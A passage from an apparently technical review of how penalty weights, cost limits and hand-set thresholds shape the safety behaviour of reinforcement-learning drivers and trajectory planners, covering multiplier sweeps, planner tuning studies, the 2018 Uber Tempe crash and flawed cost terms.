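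For each task, they also picked two fixed multipliers, one that should bring the safety cost to a looser limit and one that should bring it to a stricter limit. Comparing the two shows how much behaviour changed. The arrows run from the smaller multiplier to the larger, and the ± figures are standard deviations across the ten runs.

| Task | Multiplier | Increase | Return | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
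| Circle | 0.80 → 1.07 | 1.3 times | 45.2 ± 1.1 → 43.4 ± 3.4 | 4.8 ± 3.9 → 3.9 ± 2.6 |
| Goal | 2.31 → 4.67 | 2.0 times | 23.8 ± 0.9 → 5.8 ± 2.8 | 25.5 ± 1.8 → 8.5 ± 4.8 |
| Button | 4.33 → 7.95 | 1.8 times | 3.8 ± 1.1 → 0.3 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 4.9 → 11.4 ± 2.1 |
| Push | 0.73 → 2.24 | 3.1 times | 5.0 ± 3.5 → 0.9 ± 0.6 | 28.1 ± 5.9 → 11.9 ± 2.4 |
| Hopper | 0.07 → 1.11 | 16 times | 1,980 ± 623 → 1,292 ± 604 | 429 ± 199 → 6 ± 6 |
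| Walker2d | 0.53 → 1.19 | 2.2 times | 4,334 ± 1,189 → 2,669 ± 61 | 410 ± 319 → 3 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.79 → 1.70 | 2.2 times | 4,089 ± 1,972 → 2,862 ± 67 | 284 ± 428 → 5 ± 3 |
| Ant | 0.61 → 1.28 | 2.1 times | 4,023 ± 982 → −2,602 ± 6,697 | 506 ± 296 → 0.5 ± 1.0 |

Behaviour changed sharply in several of these cases. On the Goal task, doubling the multiplier cut the return by three quarters and the safety cost by two thirds, both far more than the spread between runs. On the Button task, a slightly smaller increase cut the return by more than 90 per cent but the safety cost by only about a fifth. The trade-off was much better on HalfCheetah, where the average return fell by 30 per cent and the safety cost by 98 per cent.

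On the Circle task, the change is small enough to be noise, but the cost may change steeply just below a multiplier of 0.80. Spoor and colleagues chose 0.80 because their smoothed curve of cost against multiplier reaches the limit of 25 there, yet the ten runs at that value had an average cost of only 4.8. They attribute the gap to smoothing. A smoothed curve can lie that far above the true cost if the costs at slightly smaller multipliers are much higher, so the cost probably falls quickly as the multiplier rises to about 0.80 and then levels off.

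Choosing a weight that meets a limit was difficult even with this much data. Only nine of the 16 fixed multipliers in the table kept the average cost within the limit. Two rules that adjust the multiplier during training did so in 12 cases and nine cases, and the best choice varied with the task and the limit. The sweep took 250 runs per task at about 23 processor core-hours each, or about 5,750 core-hours to map one task with one learning algorithm.

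The trade-off between return and cost may depend on the learning algorithm. Spoor and colleagues found a different trade-off when they replaced PPO with SAC in a smaller test on the Circle task, using 15 multipliers with five runs each.

### What kind of steepness?

Spoor and colleagues measure restrictiveness by the slope of the best achievable return plotted against cost. Where the slope is steep, a slightly stricter cost limit greatly reduces the return the robot can achieve. This slope measures sensitivity to the cost limit, not to the penalty weight.

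Suppose a robot gains 2 points of return per unit of cost up to a cost of 20, and only 0.1 points per unit after that. The best policy for any fixed penalty weight between 0.1 and 2 then has a cost of exactly 20, so a twentyfold change in the weight has no effect. But tightening the cost limit from 20 to 10 reduces the return by 20 points. The Circle task has roughly this shape, since its slope is steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter beyond it. The Button task has a nearly constant slope, so it is closer to the nearly straight trade-off described earlier, where the best policy is highly sensitive to the weight.

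The multipliers in this sweep aren't quite fixed penalties, however. The training method stretches or shrinks the push towards lower cost until it is as strong as the push towards higher return, and only then applies the multiplier. Let β be the stretching factor. The policy then changes as if the penalty were

λ · β points per unit of safety cost

and β varies during training even though λ doesn't. If the push towards lower cost weakens as the robot gets safer, β rises and so does the effective penalty. Spoor and colleagues use the scaling so that a given λ means the same thing across tasks, which makes sense for comparing methods that adjust it. But a designer who writes −100 per collision into a reward normally has no such scaling, so the sizes of the responses in the table don't transfer directly to fixed penalties in driving.

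### A steep response or noisy training?

Runs with the same λ can't differ because of λ, so large differences between them don't show that results are highly sensitive to λ, though Spoor and colleagues take them as a sign of this. If ten runs at 0.79 have costs anywhere from 0 to 900 and ten runs at 0.95 are spread over the same range, training is noisy and λ hardly matters.

Noise and steepness can still be connected, because training near a switch can end with either policy. HalfCheetah at 0.79 looks like such a case. Its average cost is 284 with a standard deviation of 428, and costs can't be negative. Seven runs at 0 and three at 950 would give nearly the same figures, an average of 285 and a standard deviation of 435. So most runs may have kept to the speed limit while a few ignored it, rather than all learning a moderately unsafe way of running. At 1.70, the standard deviation is only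 3, as if every run had settled on the safe policy.

Averages and standard deviations can't prove that the policy switches between safe and unsafe behaviour rather than changing gradually, because other sets of ten costs would give the same figures. The costs of the individual runs could show which happens. If the policy switches, the runs should form two clusters, with more of them in the safe cluster as the penalty weight λ rises. If it changes gradually, all the runs should shift together. An engineer would handle the two cases differently, because a small correction to λ makes the car slightly safer when the response is gradual, but near a switch it changes the odds that the next training run produces an unsafe car.

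With the multiplier fixed at 1.28, Ant's cost is almost zero in every run, which would make this the best multiplier in the table on safety alone. But its return averages −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697. With an automatically adjusted multiplier, the same robot's return was about 3,300 at a cost within the same limit, so some of the fixed-multiplier runs must have failed outright.

### How small is a small change?

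These experiments also share no standard for what counts as a small change in the weight. Neighbouring multipliers in the robot sweep differ by 21 per cent, while the smallest step in the pedestrian experiment's collision penalty, relative to the goal reward, is 50 per cent. Tang and colleagues' simulated cars became too timid after a twentyfold increase. It may be reasonable for a policy to change after an increase that large, but a policy that changes after a 5 per cent increase is a problem, because few designers could justify choosing a penalty of 100 over one of 105.

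Even the 21 per cent grid would probably miss the middle policy in the earlier example when that policy's return is raised to 65, because the range of weights that selects it is only 7 per cent wide.

A finer grid helps only if the measurements are precise enough. The two strictest fixed weightings in the pedestrian experiment gave collision rates of 12.1 and 11.2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an engineer would need about 20,000 test drives per weighting. At crash rates anywhere near those of human drivers, the number would be far larger. These numbers account only for random variation between test drives. Results also vary between training runs, and only more training runs can reduce that uncertainty.

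### Weights that don't carry over

A penalty weight that worked elsewhere can be badly wrong in a new setting, so borrowing one is not a reliable way to avoid a sweep. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) show this in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, again with simulated robots. They train a policy on recorded data, then improve it through practice. On a task called BallCircle, an algorithm that learned from recorded data ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while the algorithm that continued the training through practice needed about 0.65.

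The two values differ by a factor of about 2,300 on the same task, but this gap doesn't measure how sharply behaviour changes with the penalty. The algorithms estimate future cost differently, so a multiplier of 1,500 in one isn't equivalent to 1,500 in the other. The recorded data also contain hardly any unsafe events, which makes the learned cost estimates unreliable. The comparison does show that the right weight depends on the learning method as much as on the task. Chen and colleagues also tried starting the practice phase with a multiplier of zero and letting the usual rule raise it. The robot then heavily exceeded the limit and learned more slowly than with a good starting value found by experiment.

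Weights don't carry over easily between tasks either. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply a multiplier to a policy that has already finished training. They tested it in a small grid world and on four simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. A part of the network predicts the safety cost ĉ of each possible action, and the policy then chooses action A with a probability proportional to

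π(A) · exp(−λ · ĉ(A))

where π(A) is the original probability. A larger λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely.

To find out how large λ can usefully be, the researchers tried fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. They set the ceiling at the largest value up to which the average return stayed above 75 per cent of its level without a multiplier. They set a separate ceiling for each of the five environments, even though the method already scales the cost to its normal variation in each one. The 75 per cent threshold is a choice, but other researchers could reuse it to define when λ is too large.

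The formula also gives the steepness of the response. Kwon and colleagues prove that, with the history of the drive held fixed, the average predicted cost falls as the multiplier λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of that cost over the available actions. Suppose the choice is between a safe action with a predicted cost of 0 and a risky one with a cost of 1. Changing λ then has the most effect when the policy takes each action about equally often, and very little when it nearly always takes the same one. If the policy takes the risky action half the time, the variance is 0.25, and raising λ by 0.1 lowers the probability of that action by about 2.5 percentage points. If it takes the risky action 1 per cent of the time, the same increase lowers the probability by only 0.1 points.

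This result covers only the predicted cost of the next step. Different actions lead to different situations, so the cost of a whole run can rise when λ does. With the Ant robot, 18.4 per cent of runs exceeded the limit under the adjusted multiplier, compared with 21.0 per cent under no multiplier. But the runs over the limit exceeded it by about 12 units on average, up from about 7, and the average safety cost rose.

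## Do trajectory planners and vehicles on public roads show the same sensitivity?

Weight sweeps should be easier with trajectory planners than with learned drivers, because planners need no retraining, but the published sweeps have produced conflicting results. One planner finished its test drives under widely different weights, while changing another's weights could turn a near miss into a collision. The best-documented case from public roads involves hand-set thresholds rather than weights.

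### How a small change of weight swaps the winner

*Tuning and Costs Analysis for a Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Said, Talj and colleagues, 2022) describes a common type of planner. Ten times a second, it generates candidate paths that each shift the car sideways along a smooth curve and then run parallel to the lane. It measures how far the car could travel along each path before meeting an obstacle, and rules out paths that leave too little room for a comfortable stop. It then scores the remaining paths on five weighted costs and selects the one with the lowest total. If it rules out every path, it takes the one with the longest obstacle-free distance and brakes hard.

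Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane and two candidate trajectories pass the check. The car can brake and wait behind the van, or steer around it with little room to spare. Let w be the weight on closeness to obstacles, with a weight of 1 on the other costs. All the numbers here are invented.

| Path | Delay | Leaving the lane | Closeness | Total at w = 1.9 | Total at w = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
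| Brake and wait | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Pass around | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |

At 1.9 the car passes the van, and at 2.1 it stops. The switch comes where the extra closeness of passing exactly cancels its savings on the other costs:

w = (6 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 2

If the van's driver has gone to lunch and waiting has a delay cost of 20, the planner switches at w = 9 instead, and changing w from 1.9 to 2.1 has no effect. A planner's sensitivity therefore depends on how often it encounters scenes where two candidate trajectories have almost the same score.

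The car has to either stop behind the van or drive around it, because a path halfway between the two leads into the van's rear corner. As w rises towards 2, the planner may choose a slightly wider pass if the road has room. Unlike the learned policies in earlier sections, a planner of this kind doesn't mix the two behaviours at random.

Near a tie, the car can also switch between decisions while driving. With w at exactly 2, waiting scores 8. If sensor noise makes the closeness of passing jump between 2.9 and 3.1 from one cycle to the next, the score for passing jumps between 7.8 and 8.2, and the planner alternates between steering out and braking. To prevent this, Said and colleagues include a consistency cost that grows with the distance between a candidate path and the path chosen a moment earlier. In the example, an extra cost of 0.5 for switching would keep the car on its first choice.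 However, in their simulations a high consistency weight delayed lane changes until the last possible moment and made them violent.

### A robust planner and a sensitive one

Said and colleagues tested 50 random sets of weights on a simulated Renault Zoe. They varied the weights on smoothness, lane tracking and consistency from 5 to 40 per cent each, on longitudinal safety from 5 to 65 per cent, and on lateral safety from 5 to 50 per cent. Longitudinal safety measures the distance to the first obstacle along a path. Lateral safety measures how close the neighbouring paths come to an obstacle, and pushes the car towards the middle of the free space.

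With all 50 sets of weights, the car steered around two stationary obstacles 15 metres apart and overtook a vehicle moving at 40 km/h. A harder drive added a narrow passage and an oncoming vehicle, and the car completed it with 46 of the 50 sets. The four failures all happened at the narrow passage, with a lateral safety weight below 10 per cent and a lane-tracking weight above 30 per cent. In those runs, the car kept to the lane when it needed to move to the middle of the gap.

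Said and colleagues then narrowed the ranges to 5–10 per cent for smoothness and consistency, 5–15 per cent for lane tracking and 15–65 per cent for each safety weight. The car completed the difficult drive with all 50 new sets of weights, and its final positions were within 5 metres of one another. They conclude that the planner is robust to changes in its weights and needs no retuning for new driving conditions.

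The result is real but supports a narrower conclusion than that. In the reduced ranges, the lateral safety weight cannot be smaller than the lane-tracking weight, so the researchers had already removed the region where the failures occurred. They also tested the ranges on the same drive they had watched before choosing them. Even on that drive, 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent among the allowed weights.

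Finishing a drive is also a coarse test of the weights. When the cars steered around the two stationary obstacles, some with a smoothness weight above 12 per cent or a consistency weight above 13 per cent cornered at more than 4 metres per second squared, hard enough to throw a passenger sideways. The final weights were 8 per cent for smoothness, 8 for consistency, 14 for lane tracking, 40 for longitudinal safety and 30 for lateral safety. A designer could therefore change the smoothness weight by half and the car would still finish the route, but the passenger might be uncomfortable.

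Said and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier planner by Mouhagir and colleagues (2017), which they describe as very sensitive to its weights, with some combinations unsuitable for real-time use. That planner's candidate paths were clothoids, curves whose curvature changes steadily along their length. Said and colleagues suggest that the shape of the candidate paths affects a planner's sensitivity to its weights, but they didn't run the two planners on the same drives. The two studies may also have used different ranges of weights. Said and colleagues had already excluded values that gave unreasonable paths in preliminary simulations, and a study that included such values would find more failures.

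The collision check may also explain the difference. When a planner removes dangerous paths before scoring, a low safety weight can make the car pass close to an obstacle but can't easily make it choose a path straight into one. However, clothoid planners can have such protection too. *Integrating safety distances with trajectory planning by modifying the occupancy grid* describes one that adds safety distances to its map of free and occupied space. If the 2017 planner did the same, the check alone can't explain the difference.

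The check also did not prevent the four failures at the narrow passage. It examines only the paths available at that moment, and the weights have already determined the car's position by the time it reaches the gap. A car that has stayed close to the lane centre for too long may have no safe path left except to stop.

The check also makes behaviour depend somewhat less on the weights and more on the check's threshold. If the planner rejects any pass that leaves less than 1 metre of clearance, the check allows a pass at 1.01 metres and rules out one at 0.99, whatever the weights. An engineer who finds that the weights hardly matter may have tuned the planner mainly by choosing that threshold.

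### The same weight in a different scene

Said and colleagues rescale each cost before weighting it, so that the best candidate in the current fan gets 0 and the worst gets 1. This makes curvature comparable with distance, but a fixed weight then has a different effect in each scene.

If two candidates have curvature costs of 1 and 2, and costs across the fan run from 0 to 4, the two differ by 0.25 after scaling. If the road widens and the fan gains a sharp swerve with a cost of 10, they differ by only 0.1. A smoothness weight of 8 per cent then separates them no more than 3.2 per cent did before, although neither path has changed. Adding the swerve can therefore change which of the two paths the planner chooses, even if the swerve is not a serious option itself.

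Arnay and colleagues (2016), whose study Elsner (2018) reviews in *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning*, varied the weights in the planner of a converted golf car with a top speed of about 20 km/h. The planner weighted distance to obstacles, path length, distance from the lane centre, curvature and consistency. In simulation, the researchers varied each weight from 0 to 1 while keeping the other four at values found by experiment. The start, goal and obstacles stayed fixed.

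As expected, a higher weight on the lane centre kept the car nearer the centre but brought it closer to obstacles, and a higher weight on obstacles did the reverse. Elsner found no clear pattern for curvature, which all the weights seemed to affect together. Changing one weight at a time can miss dangerous combinations. In the later study by Said and colleagues, the four cars that failed had both a low safety weight and a high lane-tracking weight. A test that started from sensible values and changed only one of these weights might not have found the problem.

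Arnay and colleagues also ranked whole sets of weights. When they judged the drives by distance to obstacles and to the lane centre, the winning set gave obstacles and path length a weight of 0.2 each. When they also judged speed and curvature, the winning set gave obstacles 0.1 and path length 0.7. The obstacle weight halved because the researchers changed their definition of a good drive, while the road and the planner stayed the same.

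### When safety is only one more cost

Wartnaby and Bellan (2019), in *Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control*, built a planner without any hard ban on collisions. They had a good reason. Their simulated cars face emergencies in which every path may end in a crash, and a planner that forbids collisions then has no answer at all. Theirs looks for the least severe outcome instead. For two vehicles A and B, it adds a collision cost of

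W · (|v_A − v_B|² + v_min² / 4)

where v_A and v_B are their velocities, v_min is the speed of the slower one, and W is the weight.

A car that hits a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second incurs a cost of 225W. If it side-swipes a neighbour travelling the same way at 14 metres per second, the cost is (1 + 49)W, or 50W. The formula therefore favours the side-swipe, which is sensible if the car must hit one or the other. But Wartnaby and Bellan had to set the collision weight W to zero in their introductory demonstration, because a car might otherwise side-swipe its neighbour whether or not the neighbour was making room. The demonstration relied instead on a separate cost for coming close to other vehicles.

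They first found workable weights by trial and error, then tried to improve them numerically. Their algorithm changed one weight at a time. If the result improved, it kept the change and took a larger step next time. Otherwise it reversed direction and took a smaller one. After each pass through the weights, it moved to a new traffic scenario with up to six vehicles. The score penalised severe collisions much more heavily than lost speed.

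The weights never settled satisfactorily. In many random scenarios, no change to the weights improved the outcome, so the algorithm had no indication of how to adjust them. In others, the outcome could jump from a collision to no collision, or from a side-swipe to a head-on crash into the obstacle. The algorithm would then adjust a weight to fix one scenario, probably making others worse.

This is the most direct evidence here that a planner's behaviour can change abruptly with its weights, though Wartnaby and Bellan give no figures for how much the weights had to change. Automatic tuning may still work. Their algorithm judged each change to the weights on one scenario at a time, where a single switch in behaviour can greatly alter the score. If it had averaged over 1,000 scenarios, a switch in one of them would have moved the average by only a thousandth as much. They suggest a genetic algorithm,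 which keeps many sets of weights and recombines the best.

The planner also showed the alternation described above. Two cars in the outer lanes each faced an obstacle, with one free gap between them. Both planned to take the gap, detected the other's plan and braked, then detected the other braking and planned to take the gap again. Starting one car 5 metres ahead resolved this, but smaller differences sometimes didn't. Wartnaby and Bellan propose adding random noise to break the tie, and a memory of the last plan, which would act much like the consistency cost.

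Without rival manoeuvres, planner weights can be far more forgiving. Wu, Nenchev and Rathgeber (2024), in *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles*, tuned five weights of a BMW planner that only follows a lane. They adjusted the weights until the simulated car resembled one recorded drive by a human on a test track, through a right-hand bend entered at about 90 km/h and a tight left-hand bend at about 60. Starting from the same hand-tuned values, three optimisation methods gave three different answers:

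| Method | Weight on lane position | Weight on direction | Ratio of the two | Deviation from the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 3.44 | 0.54 | 6.4 | 34.9 |
| Gradient descent | 9.59 | 0.54 | 17.9 | 29.6 |
| Kalman filter | 0.76 | 0.11 | 6.7 | 32.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.93 | 1.64 | 2.4 | 28.2 |

As with reward terms, only the ratios between the weights matter. The ratio in the table varies more than sevenfold between the three methods, but their deviations from the human driver differ by at most 13 per cent. Gradient descent almost tripled the weight on lane position and barely changed the other four, and the deviation fell by 15 per cent, so this is close to a test of a single weight.

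The form of the optimisation problem explains much of this low sensitivity. The planner minimises a sum of squares under linear limits, so the problem has a single minimum, which usually moves gradually as the weights change. A van in the lane would split the problem into passing and waiting, each with its own minimum. Wu and colleagues tested no obstacles, so their result provides little evidence about sensitivity to collision penalties.

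### How much work is the tuning?

Each added weight multiplies the number of combinations to test. Trying five values for each of five weights means testing 3,125 combinations. Said and colleagues sampled 50 at random because a full grid would have been too large. Elsner lists the 14 cost terms that CommonRoad, a motion-planning benchmark, offers for building cost functions. Trying five weights for each of those terms would give about 6 billion combinations.

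It also takes thousands of driving scenarios or more to judge one set of parameters, according to *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes tuning at Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo driving platform, where an engineer changes the planner's parameters, runs simulations and then tests the car on the road. Engineers traditionally start with simple scenes and move on to harder ones, and each new scene in which the car drives badly may require more tuning or another parameter. Some costs also rise and fall together, which can make the tuned planner unstable.

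Fan and colleagues replace this loop with a cost function learned from recorded human driving. They kept 718 million frames from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving and compared them with 2.8 billion randomly generated paths. They then ran more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each, or some 113 hours of simulated driving per pass. By July 2018, cars with the tuned planner had covered more than 25,000 miles on roads. The team doesn't report how many hours hand-tuning had taken, and they compare their system with another learned cost function, so the time saved is unknown.

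Baidu did publish tuning times for a simpler part of the car, the controller, which turns a planned path into steering, throttle and braking but doesn't choose the path. In *A Learning-Based Tune-Free Control Framework for Large Scale Autonomous Driving System Deployment*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report that tuning the controller's 11 parameters by hand took about 120 hours. An automatic tuner needed about 800 trials and six to seven hours on a cluster of 130 processors.

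The tuner uses Bayesian optimisation. After each trial, it updates a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the parameters, then tries values that look promising or for which the estimate is still uncertain. For one part of the controller, it reached values close to those engineers had already found. For another, it found different values that performed better in simulation, but the team had not yet tested them on the road.

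Tuning this controller still depended on hand-set weights. The tuner scores each trial by a weighted sum of up to 41 measures of accuracy, safety, comfort and actuator wear, and engineers chose the weights from experience. Wang and colleagues call this a drawback, but add that the same weights can be reused for different vehicle models. The automation therefore saves the most work when a company adapts one design to many vehicles.

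The same speed-up may not carry over to a planner. The controller trials took about 30 seconds each because they covered only seven typical scenarios. If tuning a planner needed 800 trials of 113 simulated hours each, it would take about 90,000 hours, or more than ten years, of simulated driving. A large computer cluster can do that, but engineers would still have to decide how many late passes are as bad as one near miss before the tuner could rank the results.

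### Hand-set thresholds on a public road

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the software's braking rules in its report. These rules are thresholds that engineers set by hand, and the case shows how much may depend on a few such numbers when a designer trades safety against smooth driving. It doesn't show how a car responds to a change of penalty, because the thresholds are not penalties in a reward function or weights in a planner's cost function.

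The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The rate at which acceleration changes is called jerk, and passengers feel a high jerk as a jolt. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

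Uber told investigators that it used the delay because it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for no reason. Its crash records make that fear understandable. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle, 25 times from behind. The report doesn't attribute the rear-end crashes to needless braking, but a car that often stopped without cause would presumably be hit from behind more often.

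Once that second had passed, the car braked as hard as the two limits allowed if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without trying to reduce the force of the impact.

That condition creates a jump much like the one between two candidate paths, but without any weight on collisions. Suppose the car is travelling at 43 mph when the second ends, with a stationary obstacle ahead and no way around it. Within the limits, it needs about 39.3 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the car brakes fully and stops in time, but if it is 39 metres away, the car slows only gently, even though full braking would have cut the speed at impact to about 4 mph.

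In Tempe, radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, while the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path and recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The one-second suppression used up most of the remaining time, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

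At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, if it had begun to brake at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit meant it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. With a jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed and the same maximum braking, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes, but they suggest that removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little and that the jerk limit mattered more.

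A heavier collision penalty would have made little difference during the first four seconds after detection, because the software predicted no collision to penalise. The NTSB also found that the operator was looking down until about a second before the crash, while her phone streamed a television programme, and that Uber's poor oversight of its operators contributed to the crash.

Uber later removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it had resumed public testing on a one-mile loop, and by August 2019 it was testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed the car has more time to recheck a doubtful object before it must brake hard, so the lack of extra false alarms doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

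Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian about 88 metres away and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. That version also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Braking that early would have made an emergency stop unnecessary, so most of the improvement in the replay probably came from better recognition and prediction rather than the new braking limits.

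## Can the fault lie in what is penalised rather than how much?

A penalty weight changes how much a measure of danger counts, but it can't correct the measure. If a cost gives two situations the same value although one is far more dangerous, their values will still be equal whatever the weight.

Driver, a simple highway simulator, has a hand-written cost with this fault. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use a version in which the car earns 10 points per unit of road. It loses 1 point for leaving the road, driving backwards or straying from the middle of the lane, and 100 for a collision, which ends the drive. They warn that such a reward can still produce unsafe driving, so they add a separate safety cost. The car incurs a cost of 1 when it leaves the road, drives backwards, breaks the speed limit or comes too close to another vehicle.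 A vehicle at a distance of dx sideways and dy lengthways is too close if

exp −b(c₁dx² + c₂dy²) + ba ≥ 0.4

with a = 0.01, b = 30, c₁ = 10 and c₂ = 2.

The printed formula has no bracket to show where the exponent ends. If the whole expression is the exponent, taking logarithms gives

10dx² + 2dy² ≤ 0.01 + 0.916/30 ≈ 0.0405

This is an ellipse that reaches about 0.064 simulator units to each side of the car and 0.142 units ahead and behind. If the exponent ends before "+ ba", the ellipse reaches 0.088 and 0.196 units, 38 per cent further.

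None of the five numbers in the formula is a distance, so their effects are hard to guess. On the first reading, halving b widens the zone by about a third, halving the 0.4 widens it by a quarter, and doubling a widens it by 12 per cent.

The formula doesn't include speed, and the separate speed limit doesn't depend on how close other vehicles are. A car overtaking a slower one with dx at 0.07, just outside the zone, can slow down first or pass at full speed. Neither choice incurs a cost for closeness, and passing at full speed makes more progress, so a heavier weight on the safety cost can't make slowing down the better choice. Yet a car standing 0.1 units behind another in a stationary queue incurs a cost of 1 at every step, and a heavier weight only increases the penalty for queueing.

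Learning reduces the fault a little, because training takes later penalties into account. If the car approaches a stationary vehicle too fast to stop outside the zone, it will incur the penalty when it enters. But a fast approach that ends just outside the zone incurs no penalty. The 100-point collision penalty also discourages passing at full speed if the other car sometimes swerves, but the car being trained has to learn this from crashes.

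Before starting a weight sweep, an engineer can check whether tuning could help by comparing the unweighted scores on each term for a drive that people would call good and one they would call bad. If the bad drive scores at least as well on every term, no set of positive weights will rank the good drive above it, and the reward needs a new or corrected term.

### When leaving the lane is the safe act

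A car may have to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, use this case to argue that a fixed cost for time outside the lane is brittle. Two seconds outside the lane may be acceptable at low speed around an obstacle but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road or in bad weather. So the right form of the cost and the right tolerance both depend on the situation.

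Suppose a reward has two terms, progress and time outside the lane, and a deer is standing in the road. A car that swerves spends two seconds outside its lane and loses a little progress. A car that hits the deer loses nothing on either term if the simulator counts only collisions with vehicles. No positive weight on lane-keeping can therefore make the car swerve, and a larger weight lowers the reward for swerving even further.

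Adding a penalty of P points for hitting an animal changes this. Let λ be the penalty per second outside the lane, and suppose that cutting a bend on a clear road takes the car out of its lane for two seconds and gains g points. The car swerves for the deer if 2λ is below P, and stays in its lane at the bend if 2λ is above g. Any λ between g/2 and P/2 produces both behaviours. A fixed weight can work once the missing term is added, as with the reward for arriving at the saturated junction.

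The pothole argument has more force against a limit on a separate safety cost. Suppose a deer appears on one drive in 20, so good driving averages 0.1 seconds outside the lane per drive, and the engineer sets the cost limit there. The limit caps the average time outside the lane, but the reward determines where the car uses that time. If hitting an animal doesn't affect the reward, the car gets the most reward by using all of the time to cut bends, and it hits every deer while staying within the limit.

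A designer could write the exceptions into the cost, but Low and colleagues say it would then have to depend on the size of the pothole, the animal's behaviour, the car's speed and the weather. They warn that an over-engineered specification may have unintended consequences, and propose learning the cost from labels that accept or reject whole drives. The pothole is only an illustration in their paper. Their main tests use simulated robots in tasks where the true cost is known.

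### Near misses and the blocked lane

Many rewards penalise only collisions, so a near miss receives the same penalty as a drive on an empty road. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) object in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that such rewards ignore the risk of the actions that lead up to a crash.

A collision-only penalty takes no points off for a near miss on a single drive, but training maximises the average score over many drives. If one near miss in 1,000 turns into a crash and a crash loses 50 points, each near miss loses 0.05 points on average. With enough experience, a collision-only penalty would therefore discourage near misses in proportion to their real risk, but the car may need thousands of near misses to learn this. A penalty for each near miss gives feedback at once, but its designer has to guess the size. If the designer sets it at 0.5 points when the risk is worth 0.05,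 the car will give up as much as ten times more points than it should to avoid passing close.

A collision-only penalty also leaves out harm that doesn't depend on a crash. A car that misses a cyclist by five centimetres frightens both the cyclist and its own passenger. If designers care about that fright for its own sake, they need a separate term for it, which no collision weight can replace.

Abouelazm and colleagues take their main example of irrational driving, in which a stationary obstacle blocks the car's lane, from the audit by Knox and colleagues. A human driver would wait for as long as the obstacle stayed there, but a car using a learned policy may drive into it, because the points it loses by waiting eventually exceed the collision penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that changing the weights may reduce this problem but can't fully solve it.

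That depends on how the task ends. Suppose the car loses 0.1 points per second of waiting and 50 for a collision. Crashing then scores higher once the wait exceeds 500 seconds. If the drive ends after 200 seconds, waiting can lose at most 20 points, so any collision penalty above 20 makes crashing score worse than waiting. Discounting later points has a similar effect, because it caps the loss from even an endless wait. Raising the collision penalty fails only if the wait has no limit and later points are not discounted, because the loss from waiting then eventually exceeds any finite penalty.

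A more direct remedy is to correct the waiting term, which penalises delays the car can't avoid. Abouelazm and colleagues do part of this by ending the drive without a penalty when time runs out, since a car may have good reason to wait at an intersection. But their reward also has a term for staying near a desired speed of 4 metres per second, and with their constants this term deducts 0.125 points per step from a stationary car. Touching the obstacle at a crawl loses 25 points, plus some for the risk of the approach. Without discounting, waiting a few hundred steps could therefore score worse than a slow collision.

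### A penalty that follows the risk

To give the car feedback before a crash, Abouelazm and colleagues add a risk penalty at every step. The first part of it depends on the distance to another vehicle or obstacle:

[((|dx| − cx) / rx)^Px + ((|dy| − cy) / ry)^Py + 1]^(−P)

Here dx is the lengthways distance between the two vehicles and dy is the sideways distance. The vehicles would touch at distances cx and cy, and rx and ry are the clearances the designer wants, set at 2 metres and half a metre. The exponent P is 4, while Px and Py are 2 or 4 depending on how the vehicles are moving relative to each other.

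As written, the formula gives almost no penalty to a car directly behind another, because the sideways difference dy − cy is then negative and raising it to an even power makes it large. The code presumably treats such negative values as zero. If so, the penalty is 0.78 at a gap of 1 metre, 0.06 at 2 metres and less than 0.001 at 3 metres. It is graded, but falls so steeply around the chosen clearance that it works much like a threshold.

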